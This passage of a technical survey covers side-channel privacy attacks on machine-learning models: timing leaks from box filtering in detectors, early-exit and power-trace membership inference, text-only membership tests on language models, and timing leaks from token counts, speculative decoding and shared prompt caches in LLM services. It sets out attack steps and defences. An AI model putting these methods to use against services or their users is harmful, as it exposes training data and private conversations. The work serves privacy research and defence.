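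In another latency attack in the survey by Gu and colleagues, raising the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000 on a desktop graphics card increased the total time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. If the extra time grows with the square of the number of boxes, adding one box to each copy in a picture with 25 copies and 100 boxes per copy would take about 9 microseconds more. On a connection whose delays vary by a millisecond, the attacker would have to average more than 10,000 runs to detect that difference. This is only an extrapolation, and none of these studies tested whether the time still reveals confidence. A service that filters boxes in slow code, or on an ordinary processor, could leak much more.

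### Hiding the filtering time

Constant-time inference would make every answer take as long as the slowest possible picture needs. Biton and colleagues considered this impractical because the simple version of NMS they studied can run for minutes or even hours in the worst case.

That objection is weaker for newer detectors, which cap the number of boxes they pass to the filter. According to the re-evaluation that Gu and colleagues describe, the cap is 25,000 boxes for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8. On a graphics processor, no attack could produce enough boxes to make filtering exceed the time limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds that the researchers took from real applications. On an ordinary processor, filtering could take more than 2 seconds for YOLOv5 but stayed under half a second for YOLOv8. A photo service could therefore run YOLOv8 and hold every answer until a little over half a second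 had passed, but a car whose camera delivers 30 pictures a second could not wait that long.

An operator can bound the running time by limiting the number of boxes that enter the filter, but Wang and colleagues point out that this limit is hard to choose. A high limit still lets phantom boxes through, while a low one may remove real objects from a picture of a crowd. YOLO software also limits the number of detections it returns, to 300 by default, but it applies this limit after the filtering. Lowering it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, so the running time would leak the same information as before.

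Random delays are a weaker defence. Biton and colleagues note that the delays would have to be about as large as the variation they are meant to hide, and that even then they do not always prevent leakage. In the dataset inference attack, averaging over many pictures already evens out some of the randomness.

Faster filtering shrinks the signal, so Biton and colleagues recommend efficient parallel versions of NMS. These versions do not run in constant time, but the timing differences become small enough that modest delays might cover them. Each query also takes the attacker less time, so an operator should still measure the remaining differences.

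### Detectors without the filtering step

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that most detectors built on convolutional networks still filter boxes with NMS. This is an informed judgement, since Jocher and colleagues develop YOLO models but did not count deployed systems. Among the YOLO versions, YOLOv10 dropped NMS in 2024 and YOLO26 in 2026. Wang and colleagues had rejected removing NMS on edge devices because detectors without it were too slow and old software was difficult to replace. The first reason no longer holds in general, since Jocher and colleagues report that the smallest YOLO26 model runs up to 43% faster on an ordinary processor than its predecessor, but old software remains an obstacle.

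YOLO26 is trained to avoid duplicates. One branch of the network learns to assign several boxes to each object, which makes learning easier, while a second branch learns to assign exactly one. In normal use, only the second branch produces output, a list of at most 300 detections that needs no filtering. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, likewise produces a fixed set of 300 predictions.

A product that uses YOLO26 may still have a filtering step. Operators can choose the first branch, which uses NMS and is usually slightly more accurate. The export program also switches to the first branch automatically when the software that will run the model on a device doesn't support an operation the second branch needs. The operator therefore has to check the exported model to see which branch it uses.

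*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured the running times of three such detectors, YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, under perturbations that caused many false detections. The running times stayed within 1% of normal, even when the number of detections rose sharply. Biton and colleagues' attacks would have no filtering time to measure on these detectors.

A complete camera system may still take longer when there are more detections. Many systems pass the detections to a tracker, which matches them with objects from earlier frames and takes longer as their number grows. The strongest attacks in *TrackFlood* made the whole system take more than 13 times as long as usual. An attacker who timed the system might learn how many detections the tracker received. But with one box per object, that number changes only when an object crosses the detection threshold, so it would add little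 for an attacker who already sees the labels.

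## Early-exit networks and power traces: membership inference with a side channel

A multi-exit network stops computing once it is confident enough in its answer, so its running time reveals something about its confidence. An attacker can use that time to help decide whether a record was in the training data. With a probe on the device, an attacker can also run a membership test on ordinary networks without seeing any output.

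### Why training records leave early

A multi-exit network is an ordinary network, called the backbone, with small extra classifiers attached at several depths. If the highest confidence score at an exit is above a threshold *τ*, the network returns that exit's label and skips the remaining layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, built such networks with two to six exits. For CIFAR-10, adding exits to a VGG-16 network halved the number of operations per image, from 0.63 to 0.31 billion, while accuracy stayed at about 80%.

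Training raises the scores of the training records at every exit, so these records tend to cross the threshold at an earlier exit. For example, if the threshold *τ* is 0.9, a training photograph that scores 0.93 at the first exit leaves there, while a similar new photograph that scores 0.85 continues through the network. Li and colleagues found that members tended to leave at early exits and non-members at late ones.

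The exits also weakened the usual attacks. A score-based attack on VGG-16 networks for CIFAR-100 was right 87% of the time without exits and 59% with them. Li and colleagues conclude that exits reduce overfitting. The gap between training and test accuracy hardly changed, but the losses of members and non-members overlapped more. Another possible reason is that a training record that exits early never gets the near-certain score the last layer would have given it. Some of the evidence of membership would then be in the choice of exit instead of the score.

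### Adding the exit to a membership attack

Li and colleagues first assumed that the attacker knows which exit each record took. In the score-based attack, they gave the exit to the attacker's classifier as an additional input. In the label-only attack, which measures boundary distance, they grouped the records by exit and used a shadow model to set a separate distance threshold for each group. Separate thresholds help because deeper exits overfit more, which makes members and non-members easier to tell apart there.

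The experiments covered four image networks (VGG-16, ResNet-56, MobileNetV2 and WideResNet-32) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and four fully connected networks on the Purchase, Location and Texas records. Each target model was trained on a quarter of its dataset, and the attacker had half of the dataset for the shadow model.

The exit information improved attacks of both kinds across the datasets and architectures. In one attack on a WideResNet-32 for CIFAR-100, it raised the attack's accuracy from 68% to 77%. When the attacker did not know the target's architecture and used a VGG-16 as the shadow model, accuracy still rose from 72% to 79%.

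The label-only gains may be overstated, because Li and colleagues calculated the accuracy at each exit and then averaged over the exits. Suppose 90% of the records leave at an exit where the attack is right 60% of the time, and 10% at an exit where it is right 80% of the time. The attack is right for 62% of all records, but the equally weighted average is 70%. All the results are also average accuracies, so they have the weakness that Carlini and colleagues pointed out.

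### Reading the exit from the clock

A real service would not report the exit, so the attacker has to infer it from the response time. Li and colleagues submitted many images, timed each one ten times and averaged the results. The averages form one cluster per exit. To separate the clusters, the attacker fits a smooth curve to the distribution of times and splits the times at the curve's low points. The number of clusters gives the number of exits, and their order gives the depths.

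When each network had a graphics processor to itself, this method identified the exit at least 99.9% of the time. When four networks shared each processor, its accuracy averaged between 71% and 99.7%, depending on the network and dataset. The membership attack still did better with this exit information than without it.

In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed the timing result on newer hardware. They identified the exit more than 99% of the time, both on a fast graphics processor and inside an encrypted Intel SGX enclave. On the graphics processor, a VGG-16 network took 0.41 milliseconds to reach the first of six exits and 1.96 to reach the last.

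Network delays make the exit harder to identify. If the times for two exits differ by *Δ* and each measurement varies with a standard deviation of *σ*, Li and colleagues calculate that telling them apart with 95% confidence takes about

*N* = 2 · (1.96 · *σ*/*Δ*)²

queries per record. With *σ* at 10 milliseconds and *Δ* at 3, the smallest difference they considered, this is 86 queries. A boundary-distance attack may already use thousands of queries per record, so the extra cost is small. But the smallest difference that Tian and colleagues measured on their graphics processor was 0.26 milliseconds, which would take more than 11,000 queries. Faster hardware therefore protects a remote service to some extent, though not against someone who can measure the time on the same machine.

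*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) inferred membership from timing alone, without labels or scores. The attack targeted an early-exit transformer on an Intel server processor whose built-in accelerator for matrix multiplication powers down when idle. An instruction that takes about 50 clock cycles when the accelerator is on can take 20,000 when the accelerator has to power up first. A program on the same core can time its own use of the accelerator to learn whether the model has used it recently, and a remote attacker can time the model's answer.

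The attack identified 78% of members but also flagged 16% of non-members as members. If a tenth of the candidates were members, only about 35% of those flagged would be members.

### Hiding the exit

The simplest defence is to hold every answer until the deepest exit would have finished. The network can still save energy, but users no longer get faster answers. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who instead guesses the exit from the scores. The guesses were right 45% to 70% of the time, and in most cases the membership attack did worse with them than with no exit information.

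To keep some of the speed, they proposed TimeGuard, which adds a random delay to each answer. The delay is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*, so it averages about 0.8*σ*. The operator increases *σ* until knowing the exit no longer helps the attacker.

To stop attackers from averaging out the delays over repeated queries, TimeGuard computes each delay from a secret key and a fingerprint of the input, so the same input always gets the same delay. For photographs, the fingerprint is designed to stay the same under small changes, but for other records, such as shopping histories, any change produces a new one. An attacker could therefore change one purchase at a time and average the times of many near-copies, most of which would probably leave at the same exit.

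TimeGuard removes only the advantage from timing, so ordinary score-based and label-only attacks still work. Differential privacy limits all of these attacks, but two groups claim that it fails against timing. In *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022) found that a branch in PyTorch's max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, made the running time depend on the image's class. They report that an attacker with labels and running times could infer membership even when the model was trained with differential privacy. Two extra lines of code removed the timing difference. Kalyanapu and colleagues also say that differential privacy does not stop their attack.

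These claims do not contradict the guarantee, which covers any test of the trained model, including tests that use its running time. A successful attack may mean that *ε* was too large for the limit to be useful, or that the training did not meet the guarantee's conditions.

### Membership from a power trace

A network without early exits may take the same time for every input, but its power draw still varies with the numbers it processes. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) uses this variation to attack small image classifiers on two microcontrollers, a 32-bit STM32F3 and an 8-bit XMEGA. The attacker physically has the device, submits a record and measures the power draw, but sees neither the scores nor the predicted label.

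The researchers used pictures from MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, a larger collection with similar classes. They shrank every picture to 16 by 16 greyscale pixels and trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on 2,000 pictures from each collection. The attack has five steps.

1. Train four shadow models with the target's architecture, each on 2,000 pictures, and set aside another 2,000 for each as non-members.
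2. Run the shadow models on a copy of the device and record the power draw 105 million times a second. Repeat each run five times and average the traces.
3. Find the moments at which members and non-members differ most. If both groups vary equally at some moment, with standard deviation *σ* and averages *μ*₁ and *μ*₀, the score for that moment is (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)²/(2*σ*²).
4. Keep the end of the trace, where these scores are highest, and compress it to 50 numbers. Train a separate classifier for each true class to tell members from non-members.
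5. Record the target device's trace for the record in question and give it to the classifier for the record's true class.

On the STM32F3, they kept a segment of the power trace 20,000 samples long, or about 0.19 milliseconds. The strongest signal came from the search for the largest class score, the same operation that leaked logits through the electromagnetic field in Coqueret and colleagues' attack.

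To see what the traces contain, Sanjaya and Mishra trained classifiers to predict properties of the network's output from power alone. The table gives the classifiers' best balanced accuracy, which is the average accuracy across categories, on the fully connected CINIC-10 network. The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest.

| Property | From the power trace | Chance |
|---|---|---|
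| Predicted class (10 classes) | 62% | 10% |
| Whether the prediction is correct | 60% | 50% |
| Highest score (8 ranges) | 28% | 12.5% |
| Margin (9 ranges) | 21% | 11% |

They also say that the traces partly reflect entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread over the classes. The traces reveal more about which class the network chose than about how confident it was.

### Between scores and labels

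Sanjaya and Mishra compared their attack with two others. The first has access to all the confidence scores and uses the same four shadow models as theirs. The second, based on a label-only attack called DHAttack, moves the record towards a fixed reference point and compares the distance at which the label changes with the corresponding distances for 256 reference models. The table gives the AUC of each attack.

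| Network | Data | Training / test accuracy | Scores | Power, STM32F3 | Power, XMEGA | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 100% / 92% | 0.658 | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.528 |
| | FashionMNIST | 100% / 83% | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.648 | 0.602 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 85% / 25% | 0.879 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.814 |
| | CINIC-10 | 94% / 19% | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| Convolutional | MNIST | 100% / 95% | 0.609 | 0.582 | 0.578 | 0.511 |
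| | FashionMNIST | 100% / 82% | 0.695 | 0.651 | 0.659 | 0.568 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 84% / 32% | 0.773 | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| | CINIC-10 | 79% / 24% | 0.857 | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.798 |

By this measure, the power attack beat the label-only attack in 11 of 16 cases and never beat the score-based one. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the label-only attack identified more members than the power attack in 13 of the 16. On the convolutional CINIC-10 network, the label-only attack identified 13.2% of members, compared with 8.8% for the score-based attack and less than 5% for the power attack on either board. Each of these figures is based on only 20 false positives.

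The label-only attack even beat the score-based one at this false-positive rate on six of the eight networks. The difference must come from the methods. The label-only attack uses 256 models to adjust its test to each record, while the score-based attack uses an older method with only four models. A modern score-based attack such as LiRA would probably have been a stronger baseline. The results show that power traces contain membership information, but not exactly how much compared with scores or labels.

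Much of that information is whether the prediction is correct. The attacker knows the record's true class, and the trace partly reveals the predicted one. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only correctly classified pictures, the AUC on the fully connected CINIC-10 network fell from 0.907 to 0.685. On the same network, the correctness baseline was right 87% of the time and the power attack 83%. However, the baseline needs the predicted label, so an attacker who sees no output cannot use it.

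The high figures also depend on severe overfitting. A network with 94% training accuracy and 19% test accuracy would have little use in a product. On the fully connected MNIST network, increasing the training set from 200 to 5,000 images raised test accuracy from 70% to 95%. It also cut the power attack's AUC on the STM32F3 from 0.794 to 0.568, and the score-based attack's AUC from 0.897 to 0.568.

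### If the service hides even the label

Hiding the label would prevent an attacker from measuring boundary distance, but the response time would still reveal the exit, and Kalyanapu and colleagues showed that time alone can be enough for a rough membership test. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which an observer inferred the predicted class from the exit and the response time. Their own attack reveals information about a model's users rather than the people whose data trained it. A cloud provider that could not see the inputs or outputs supplied a network trained to send pictures with a chosen trait, such as "young male", to a particular exit. By timing the answers, the provider identified an average of 71% of the pictures with that trait.

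The two side channels require different access. The timing attack works remotely if the delays are steady enough, and the attacker needs only data for a shadow model and the ability to submit records and time the responses. But it works only on networks whose running time depends on the input, and with six exits it can distinguish at most six cases. The power attack works on ordinary networks, but Sanjaya and Mishra acknowledge that it requires physical access, a similar device for profiling and the record's true class. It also requires the model's architecture and data similar to the training data, although profiling on CIFAR-10 gave an AUC of 0.860 against the CINIC-10 network. Sanjaya and Mishra tested only image classifiers.

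Some newer attacks fall between these two levels of access. Sanjaya and Mishra cite one that reads a graphics processor's performance counters and another in which an ordinary Android app reads the phone's energy measurements, so neither needs a probe.

An operator can hide differences in exit timing by making every answer take equally long, but power leakage is harder to remove. When Sanjaya and Mishra removed the search for the largest score from the traces, the AUC on the STM32F3 stayed at about 0.906 for the fully connected CINIC-10 network and fell from 0.746 to 0.674 for the convolutional CIFAR-10 network. Adding random noise as large as the trace's own variation lowered the CINIC-10 AUC only to about 0.85. A manufacturer would therefore have to protect several stages of the computation, or train a model that treats members and non-members more alike.

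## Language models that return only text

A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, much as a classifier picks a label from a fixed list. An attacker with label-only access sees the tokens the model generates but not their probabilities. Many commercial services return only the text, or give probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

Most membership tests for language models use perplexity, which requires the probability of every token in the text under test. If those probabilities are *p*₁, …, *pₙ*, the perplexity is

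exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*).

A perplexity of 8 means the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Training lowers the perplexity of the training texts, so a low value suggests that a text was among them.

### Why small changes to a text reveal little

Label-only attacks on classifiers measure how far a record can change before its label does. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of this idea that Tang and colleagues had developed for fine-tuned models. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a text and compares its continuation with the true ending. The attacker then repeats this with the beginning altered by swapping neighbouring words, replacing words, or translating it into another language and back. Continuations that stay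 close to the true ending suggest that the text was in the training data.

On Pythia-6.9B, these attacks had an AUC of 0.49 to 0.51, which is no better than guessing. He and colleagues give two reasons. Pre-training usually uses each text only once or a few times, so members end up barely more stable than non-members. The attacker also cannot change text as finely as an image, where a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The smallest change to a text replaces a whole token, and that can alter the next token the model outputs whether or not the text was in the training data.

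### How PETAL estimates probabilities

He and colleagues' own attack, PETAL, estimates the perplexity from generated tokens.

1. Submit the first token of the text and let the model generate one more. Then submit the first two tokens, the first three and so on, always using the true text, so that one wrong prediction doesn't affect the next.
2. Compare each generated token with the true one. A small embedding model turns both into lists of numbers, and their similarity *s* is the product of the two lists, which is 1 for identical tokens.
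3. Do the same with a surrogate, an open model whose probabilities the attacker can see, and fit a straight line, log *p* ≈ *α* + *βs*.
4. Use this line to convert the target's similarities into estimated probabilities, and compute the perplexity from them. If it is below a threshold, guess "member".

The method assumes that a model gives related words similar probabilities. If the model continues "We all" with "like", it probably gave "love" a high probability too, whereas continuing with "hate" would suggest that it gave "love" a low one. On the texts that He and colleagues examined, the correlation between similarity and log-probability averaged 0.765.

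Suppose the line is log *p* = −4.5 + 4*s*, and the target's tokens have similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to the true ones. The estimated log-probabilities are −0.5, −2.5 and −3.5. Their average is −2.17, so the estimated perplexity is about 8.7.

The surrogate does more than set the scale, because PETAL fits a new line for each text. A least-squares line passes through the averages of its data, so the target's estimated average log-probability equals

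*L* + *β*(*s̄*(target) − *s̄*(surrogate)),

where *L* is the surrogate's own average log-probability for the text and *s̄* is each model's average similarity. A text can therefore get a low estimated perplexity simply because the surrogate finds it predictable. He and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, whose training data excluded Wikipedia, so it should not have memorised the Wikipedia texts in their tests. But if the members are easier to predict for some other reason, *L* will separate them from the non-members without any information from the target.

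### Results with and without probabilities

The table gives results for Pythia-6.9B on texts cut to 32 words. WikiMIA contains Wikipedia texts about events, and the MIMIR figures are averages over seven parts of the Pile. The reference attack subtracts the target's perplexity from GPT-2 XL's to account for texts that are easy for any model to predict.

| Attack | Sees | WikiMIA: AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | MIMIR: AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
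|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probabilities | 0.64 | 6.2% | 0.70 | 16.9% |
| Min-K% Prob | Probabilities | 0.66 | 8.8% | 0.64 | 8.3% |
| Reference | Probabilities | 0.50 | 2.1% | 0.62 | 9.4% |
| Best result of the earlier text-only attacks | Text | 0.51 | 1.0% | 0.55 | 6.2% |
| PETAL | Text | 0.64 | 4.9% | 0.67 | 14.4% |

PETAL clearly beats the earlier text-only attacks and comes close to the perplexity attack it imitates. He et al. call it comparable to attacks that use probabilities, meaning that it beats at least two of the five they tested. None of the five is strong on WikiMIA. If a tenth of the candidate texts were in the training data, only about 35% of the texts PETAL flagged at a 1% false-positive rate would be members.

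The MIMIR average also combines very different results. PETAL's AUC was 0.87 on GitHub code and 0.85 on mathematics problems, but 0.58 on arXiv papers and 0.54 on ordinary web pages.

The attack takes 127 queries for a text of 128 tokens, which cost about a cent on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, according to He and colleagues. On WikiMIA, testing only the second half of the tokens lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.61.

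### Training or date?

WikiMIA labels texts about events before a model's release as members and texts about later events as non-members. Maini and colleagues have shown that such a split can make a membership test look better than it is.

The reference attack, which compares the target's perplexity with GPT-2 XL's, had an AUC between 0.40 and 0.50 on all four models that He and colleagues tested on WikiMIA. If the members had low perplexity only because the target was trained on them, this comparison should have kept or strengthened the signal. Instead, the signal disappeared or reversed, which suggests that the members, which are older texts, are also easier to predict for a model that was not trained on them. This is not conclusive, because subtracting perplexities is a crude correction. Running PETAL's surrogate without the target would check this directly.

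MIMIR avoids the date problem by taking members from the Pile's training data and non-members from its test data. But PETAL's average AUC rose only from 0.65 on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to 0.67 on one with 6.9 billion, which should be able to memorise far more. On the mathematics problems, the ordinary perplexity attack did better on the smallest model (0.91) than on the largest (0.86). Some of the success on MIMIR may therefore also come from differences between the two groups of texts.

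*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover et al., 2026) cites several studies in which membership tests on language models performed close to chance once members and non-members came from the same distribution. He et al. argue that telling members from later texts still has practical uses. That may be true for someone sorting a large collection, but it does not settle whether such a test can prove that a company trained on a particular article.

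The tests on commercial models have the same weakness. PETAL reached an AUC of 0.67 on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 0.61 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but He and colleagues again sorted the texts by date and did not know what either model was trained on.

The attack worked better on a medical model fine-tuned from LLaMA 3.2, with an AUC of 0.87. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset many times, which leaves stronger traces of the data in the model.

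Removing duplicates from the training data hardly changed PETAL's results, and paraphrasing the tested text hardly changed its AUC. MemGuard fails for the same reason it fails on classifiers. He et al. could not test differential privacy because they knew of no public language model pre-trained with it.

### Asking the model about a person

A person may appear in many training texts without the tester having any of them. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, try to find out whether a model was trained on information about a given person or organisation. Their prompt consists of the name, a list of related names, places or dates as clues, and the question "Who is" followed by the name. For people, they use 20 clues. They vary the prompt in five ways:

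- keep the prompt but change the temperature, which controls how random the answers are
- put the clues in a different order
- give only some of the clues, chosen at random
- start with the name alone and add one clue at a time
- replace one clue at a time with an unrelated one

The tester then measures how similar the answers are in meaning, because a model that learned about the person should keep repeating the same facts. The first three methods use 14 prompts each, which gives 91 pairs of answers when the clues are reordered. When the clues are added one at a time, the tester compares each answer only with the previous one. A classifier trained on known members and non-members then uses the similarities to decide whether the person is a member.

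Zhu and Yang tested OpenLLaMA-7B, whose training data are known, on 200 members and 200 non-members of each type. For people, the best AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.80 for PETAL on texts containing the same names and clues. At a false-positive rate of 1% (two of the 200 non-members), the attack using random subsets of the clues identified up to 72.5% of members, and PETAL identified 38.0%. For organisations, the best AUC was 0.89. On the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, whose training data they could not check, the best AUC for people was 0.94. Averaging the similarities gave an AUC of 0.967 on OpenLLaMA, so the classifier added little.

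The choice of non-members makes these figures hard to interpret. Zhu and Yang invented each non-member by joining halves of two Wikipedia names and took every clue from a different, randomly chosen article, whereas a real person's clues all came from that person's own article. A model given twenty clues about football clubs, team-mates and a home town could answer "an English footballer" every time, even if its training data never mentioned the player. Unrelated clues suggest no such answer, and Qwen often described the list as a random assortment.

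The test may therefore detect whether the clues fit together rather than whether the model was trained on information about the person. Zhu and Yang expect wrong guesses about unknown people to vary from prompt to prompt, but coherent clues could make a wrong guess stable. A fairer comparison would use real people who are absent from the training data, with clues that fit together. The members also all had Wikipedia articles, so their presence in the training data was already easy to infer. The result might not hold for private individuals mentioned on a few web pages.

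### What output length reveals

A language model's running time can reveal information about the text it is processing for someone else. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) consider an eavesdropper on the network who cannot decrypt a user's messages but can see their length and arrival time. The model generates tokens one at a time, each in roughly the same time, so the total time reveals the number of tokens.

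For translations, the token count helps reveal the target language because tokenizers split some languages into more pieces than others. If each token takes 20 milliseconds, a 240-byte answer that arrives after 1.2 seconds has 60 tokens, or 4 bytes per token. If it arrives after 2.4 seconds, it has 2 bytes per token and is probably in a different language. The eavesdropper also compares the output's length with the input's, having first learned the typical values from 1,000 translations into each language.

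Zhang and colleagues ran three translation models on a server in Oregon and sent requests from Ohio. After 50 requests from the same user, they identified the target language from among 9 or 12 with an average precision of 76% to 83%. Guesses of Chinese and Russian were always right, but on one model, guesses of Spanish were right only about half the time. After a single request, precision on that same model was only 48%, even with exact token counts.

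The second attack concerns models that classify a text and explain their decision. The explanations tend to be longer for some classes than for others. An eavesdropper timing GPT-4o's responses over the internet could identify which of two classes the model had chosen with 74.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues had made this easier by including examples in the prompt that exaggerated the difference in length. Without that exaggeration, exact token counts gave 63% to 67% accuracy on the open model Gemma2-9B. GPT-4o's speed also varied with the load on OpenAI's servers, so the eavesdropper sent their own requests every minute to measure the current speed.

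A service can hide the token count by padding every answer to the longest expected length and delaying it to match. For Tower, a translation model based on Llama 2, the delay alone would increase running time by an average of 93%, compared with about 13% for the other two models. Asking for a 60-word explanation adds less overhead but is unreliable. When the attack used exact token counts, this cut its success on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9% but left it at about 80% on Gemma2-9B. Batching, in which the server processes several requests together, adds noise. Zhang and colleagues expect the signal to remain detectable because the server still returns each answer as it is completed, but they did not test this.

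### Leaks from faster generation and shared caches

Speculative decoding saves time on predictable text. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. If the large model accepts all four tokens of a draft, the user gets them in one round, but if it rejects the first, the round yields only one token. The gaps between tokens therefore show how often the large model accepts the draft tokens, which depends on the text.

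In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used these gaps to identify the topic of encrypted conversations, such as medical advice or programming, with more than 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language. An attacker who also controlled part of the prompt could recover phone or credit card numbers from the rest of it, but they showed this only on open-source systems. They told OpenAI about the attack in January 2024 and Anthropic that April, and they report defences that stop it completely. Sending tokens at a fixed pace would hide the gaps, but the pace must be slow enough to allow for rejected drafts, which loses much of the speed gained from speculative decoding. *Speedbumps* (2026) uses the same mechanism to slow the service down, by choosing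 inputs that make speculative decoding less efficient.

Prompt caching can leak information between users of a service. The server stores the computations for a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same words, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. If all users share the cache, an attacker can submit a guess and learn from a fast first token that someone else recently sent a prompt with that beginning.

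Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for such caches at 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times to prompts like the second with 250 to entirely new prompts, and reported caching only if the p-value was below 10⁻⁸. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated users for at least one model. OpenAI did so only for a model that turns text into numerical representations. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, they found sharing only within an organisation.

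The tests with random prompts proved that the caches were shared, and they exposed nobody's data. They didn't measure how hard it is to guess the beginning of a real prompt, which an attacker must do to learn something private. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that searched for hidden system prompts step by step. Giving each user a separate cache removes the leak but loses the savings from prompts that different users share. Gu and colleagues informed the affected providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

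### Timing and training data

These timing attacks expose what other people send to a service or receive from it, while PETAL and the questions about people concern the training data. None of the three timing studies tests whether response times reveal what a language model was trained on. The closest result is Kalyanapu and colleagues' membership attack on an early-exit transformer.

Speculative decoding might leak membership too, but the signal would be hard to interpret. Text would arrive faster if both the draft model and the large model had memorised a passage, because the large model would accept more drafts, but more slowly if only the large model had memorised it, because it would reject more of them. An attacker would therefore need to know something about the draft model's training data.
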